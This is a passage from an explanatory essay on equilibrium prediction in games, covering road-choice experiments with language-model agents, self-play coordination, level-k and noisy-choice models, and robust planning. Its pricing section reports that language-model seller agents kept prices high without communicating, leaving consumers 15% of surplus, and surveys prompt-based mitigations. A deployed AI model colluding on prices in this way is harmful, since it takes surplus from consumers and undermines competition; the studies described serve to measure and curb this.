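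Repeated play also makes departures harder to interpret. Goeree and Holt recount that in 1950 two researchers at the RAND Corporation had the same pair of players play 100 rounds of what became the prisoner's dilemma, and saw a fair amount of cooperation. Nash objected that this amounted to "having the players play one large multi-move game". A colluding duopoly that expects to continue indefinitely may be in an equilibrium of the repeated game, even though its output is not an equilibrium of a single round. The single-round potential function does not describe the incentives in the longer game.

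### Language models choosing between two roads

Experiments with language models allow closer control, because researchers can run many copies of one model and change a single sentence in the prompt. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose daily between two roads. If n of the N commuters take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. An even split is an equilibrium, with every trip taking 60 minutes.

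This is a congestion game. As *The Coordination Gap* (2026) notes, Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has a potential function. The structure studied in the earlier sections therefore holds exactly, except that the actions are discrete.

When the agents received a tip naming the less crowded road, trips averaged 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a sentence warning that many drivers might follow the tip and crowd that road. The average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes and could cut this to 26.4 by switching while everyone else stays put. The switch would raise the potential by 68.8, exactly the time saved. The agents almost never switched, even over 100 rounds.

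In a sample of the agents' stated reasons, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choice, but they fit its behaviour. Each agent expected the others to follow the tip, and this expectation was wrong every day. Two other model families shifted in the same direction without settling on one road, and the original model did not fully settle on one when its reasoning mode was on.

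People did much better. Twelve groups of 20 stayed close to an even split, whether they saw travel times or the tip with the warning. *The Coordination Gap* describes a similar pattern in experiments where people decide whether to enter a market of limited size. The number of entrants settles near the market's capacity, though individual choices remain hard to predict. We can therefore use equilibrium to predict the traffic on a road even when we can't predict which road a particular driver will take.

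In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

### Copies of the same model

Identical reasoning helps agents that need to make the same choice and hurts agents that need to make different ones. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in single-round games against copies of themselves. The models knew they faced copies and did not communicate. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best joint outcome, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 in games that required different choices but above 0 in games that rewarded matching. The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium benchmark in nearly all the two-player games, so copies of a model do not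 inevitably duplicate each other's choices.

Identical robots with deterministic software, however, can fail to coordinate in a symmetric situation. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* describes two such robots that need different charging bays but always make the same choice at the same time. Two cars with the same planner and d = 0 would have this problem unless something such as a lane rule or a random draw distinguished them.

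Language models come much closer to equilibrium performance in zero-sum games. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues generated new card-betting games and had twelve models play over 40,000 matches. In 27 games with known solutions, frontier models earned as much as equilibrium play would, while weaker models lost to it. Players in these games cannot miscoordinate by choosing different equilibria, so success in them is weak evidence about behaviour in merging traffic, where they can.

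### Prices that depend on the wording

Pricing experiments cast more doubt on the assumption that utilities are stable. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. The equilibrium price in a single round is close to cost. Conventional learning algorithms usually reach it, but those given only their own profits as feedback can need 100,000 to 10 million rounds.

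Language models facing the same payoffs could end up at either extreme. When each model saw the full history, including its rival's prices, and named a price every round, prices stayed high and consumers kept 15% of the surplus. When each model instead saw a summary that left out its rival's prices, and updated a probability distribution over prices every 25 or 50 rounds, consumers kept 95%. Further tests in a market with differentiated goods suggested that the information the models saw mattered more than whether they named a single price or a distribution.

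Bichler and colleagues do not claim that the high-price patterns are equilibria. Such a claim would require evidence that no seller could earn substantially more over time with a different policy while its rivals kept responding as they do. By the same reasoning, high prices alone do not prove that the sellers are out of equilibrium in the repeated game.

The agents' instructions also affect how far prices depart from equilibrium. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models raised prices without communicating, by an amount that depended on seemingly innocuous wording. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above equilibrium. Charging the sellers expected damages for high prices brought prices close to the equilibrium level. In *On the Fragility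 of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), however, an instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below equilibrium, almost to cost. A modeller who knew only the payoffs could not have predicted these differences. The modeller could treat each prompt as giving the language model a different utility, but would then have to estimate the utility again for every prompt.

### Limited reasoning and noisy choice

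Level-k models replace the assumption that agents have correct expectations about each other with a limited number of reasoning steps. A level-0 agent follows a simple rule, a level-1 agent best-responds to level 0, a level-2 agent best-responds to level 1, and so on.

Suppose level-0 drivers go to their preferred positions, and let d = 0.5. At level 1, driver 1 moves ahead to 0.75 and driver 2 drops back to −0.75. At level 2 they choose about 0.61 and −0.61, and higher levels approach the equilibrium at 0.64 and −0.64. Driver 1 goes first whatever the drivers' levels, so the model selects an equilibrium without a separate rule.

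This fails at d = 0. A level-1 driver expects the other driver to be at 0 and is indifferent between 0.70 and −0.70. A level-2 driver who thinks those two positions are equally likely chooses 0, a level-3 driver chooses 0.70 or −0.70, and higher levels keep alternating between 0 and ±0.70. Two level-2 drivers collide at 0, and two level-1 drivers who choose between 0.70 and −0.70 at random collide half the time.

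The main drawback of level-k models is that their predictions depend on the level-0 rule. At d = 0.5, there is also an equilibrium with driver 2 ahead. If the drivers are already at that equilibrium and level-0 drivers stay where they are, driver 2 stays ahead at every higher level.

In *Trajectory Entropy*, Zhang and colleagues found that the paths predicted by GameFormer, the level-k driving predictor, became less spread out at higher levels. But these levels are stages of computation and don't measure how many steps real drivers think ahead.

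Noisy-choice models such as logit equilibrium assume that people have correct expectations but make mistakes, and that mistakes are rarer when they reduce payoffs more. This fits the traveler's dilemma, where high claims cost little when R is 5. Goeree and Holt report that claims in the last rounds of the repeated version were close to logit predictions.

The amount of noise seems to vary from game to game. When Zhu and colleagues used neural networks to set the noise, people's beliefs about others' noise and the depth of reasoning separately for each game, the score rose from 82% to 97%. The score was still 96% with the depth fixed at two steps. People made noisier choices in games that were harder to work out. A forecaster therefore has to predict how confusing people will find a new kind of interaction, and a network trained on games with two actions is little help with trajectories.

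### Plans that respond to other agents

A driver who sees the other car alongside can correct a mismatch, which an open-loop plan does not allow. If both drivers are at 0.5 and only driver 2 reacts, driver 2's best response is −0.5, and they are in equilibrium after one move. If both react at once, both move to −0.5, then both return to 0.5, and so on, like two people trying to pass in a corridor.

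Ezaki and colleagues saw this pattern when their agents received no public report. In one run, all 29 agents on the slower road switched while 19 of the 21 on the other road stayed, so the next split was 48 to 2. Across runs, almost every agent changed roads every day, and trips averaged 96 minutes. The potential guarantees improvement only when agents move one at a time or in small enough steps.

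A driver's best choice also changes when the other driver can respond to it. Suppose driver 1 moves first and driver 2 then chooses its best position. At d = 0, driver 1 does best at about 0.35, and driver 2 responds by dropping back to about −0.55. Driver 1 gets −2.22 and driver 2 gets −2.41, compared with −2.25 each in the open-loop equilibrium. If driver 2's position were fixed at −0.55, driver 1 would prefer to move up to about 0.48, but it stays at 0.35 because driver 2 would respond to the move by closing part of the gap.

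The utilities here are the same as in the original game, but maximising their potential gives the wrong positions. Feedback models can represent such behaviour, but a plan then becomes a rule for every situation that might arise. The game also usually loses its potential function, as Guo and colleagues pointed out. Geiger and Straehle chose fixed trajectories for tractability and left games with changing states to future work.

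### Protection against bounded deviations

Another response is to keep fixed plans but allow for deviations from them. Qin and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume every aircraft will follow its equilibrium path exactly, because pilots make mistakes and sensors drift. In their strategically robust equilibrium, each agent's plan is the best one against the imagined adversary described earlier, which can disturb the other agents' controls within a fixed budget. The adversary picks a separate worst case for each time step. With a budget of zero, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

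The proof that the game keeps its exact potential assumes that all agents have equal budgets and obey the same linear equations of motion, and that the collision cost depends only on distance. A pair's worst-case collision cost then depends only on their relative position, so it is the same for both agents. The potential is the sum of the individual costs plus each pair's worst-case collision cost, counted once.

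With a budget of 0.5, each of the two drivers treats the gap as 0.5 smaller than it is. At d = 0, this widens the equilibrium gap from 1 to about 1.27. If one driver then slips 0.5 towards the other, the other driver's utility is about −2.66, compared with −2.92 if both had planned for a gap of 1. Even without a slip, both are slightly better off, at about −2.17 instead of −2.25, because the ordinary equilibrium gap is smaller than the gap that would be best for them jointly.

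This does not fix mismatched expectations. If both drivers expect to go first, both choose about 0.64 and collide, with utilities of −4.41, because each driver's error about the other is larger than the budget. Raising the budget doesn't help. When an adversary can close the whole gap, a driver gains nothing by keeping a little more distance, and the collision at (0, 0) becomes a local equilibrium. Above a budget of about 1.13, this collision is also the potential maximiser, because avoiding the imagined adversary loses more utility than it gains.

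For the same reason, the robust potential is no longer concave throughout each cell of the drivers' partition, but only where the gap is larger than the budget, so the cells would have to be restricted to that region. Qin and colleagues start their solver at the ordinary equilibrium, which makes it less likely to stop at a collision.

In simulations, the robust method made paths more cautious mainly where caution was needed. It changed the paths of two aircraft flying head-on 2.3 times as much as those of two flying in parallel, while simply raising the collision penalty changed both pairs' paths by similar amounts. With two to eight agents, the robust solver took 1.41 to 2.01 times as long as the ordinary one. The experiments measured paths and running times, but did not test how often agents collide when some of them deviate.

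### Telling the failures apart

The equilibrium concept and the potential-game form can fail independently, as these cases show:

| Case | Exact potential | Outcome is a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two drivers who both play 0.5 | yes | no |
| Warned GPT agents on two roads | yes | no |
| Cournot duopoly that colludes | yes | not of a single round |
| Traveler's dilemma, R = 5 | no | no |
| Traveler's dilemma, R = 180 | no | for most pairs |
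| Pursuer and evader at (0, 0) | no | yes |

The traveler's dilemma has no exact potential because the bonus goes from one player to the other. If player 1 moves from 200 to 220, player 2 moves from 210 to 230, and they then move back in the same order, their gains sum to −4R, but an exact potential would require a sum of zero. One can still find the equilibrium without a potential, so the lack of one does not explain why the prediction fails when R is 5.

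You can check whether a game has a potential by comparing the cross-derivatives of the agents' payoffs, or by adding up the agents' gains around loops of single-agent action changes. If it has no potential, a solver for general games or an approximate potential may be enough. You can check whether the agents are in equilibrium by computing how much each could gain by changing only its own action. If these gains are large, a better solver won't help, and the model needs different assumptions about expectations, noise or timing.

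Both tests depend on having the right utilities. Payoffs are known in paid experiments and on simulated roads, though people may care about more than their payments. For traffic recordings, the forecaster has to estimate the utilities. If the estimate assumes that the recorded drivers were in equilibrium, the same recordings will tend to look like equilibrium play. A meaningful test needs utilities estimated from another source, such as the same drivers' behaviour on an empty road.
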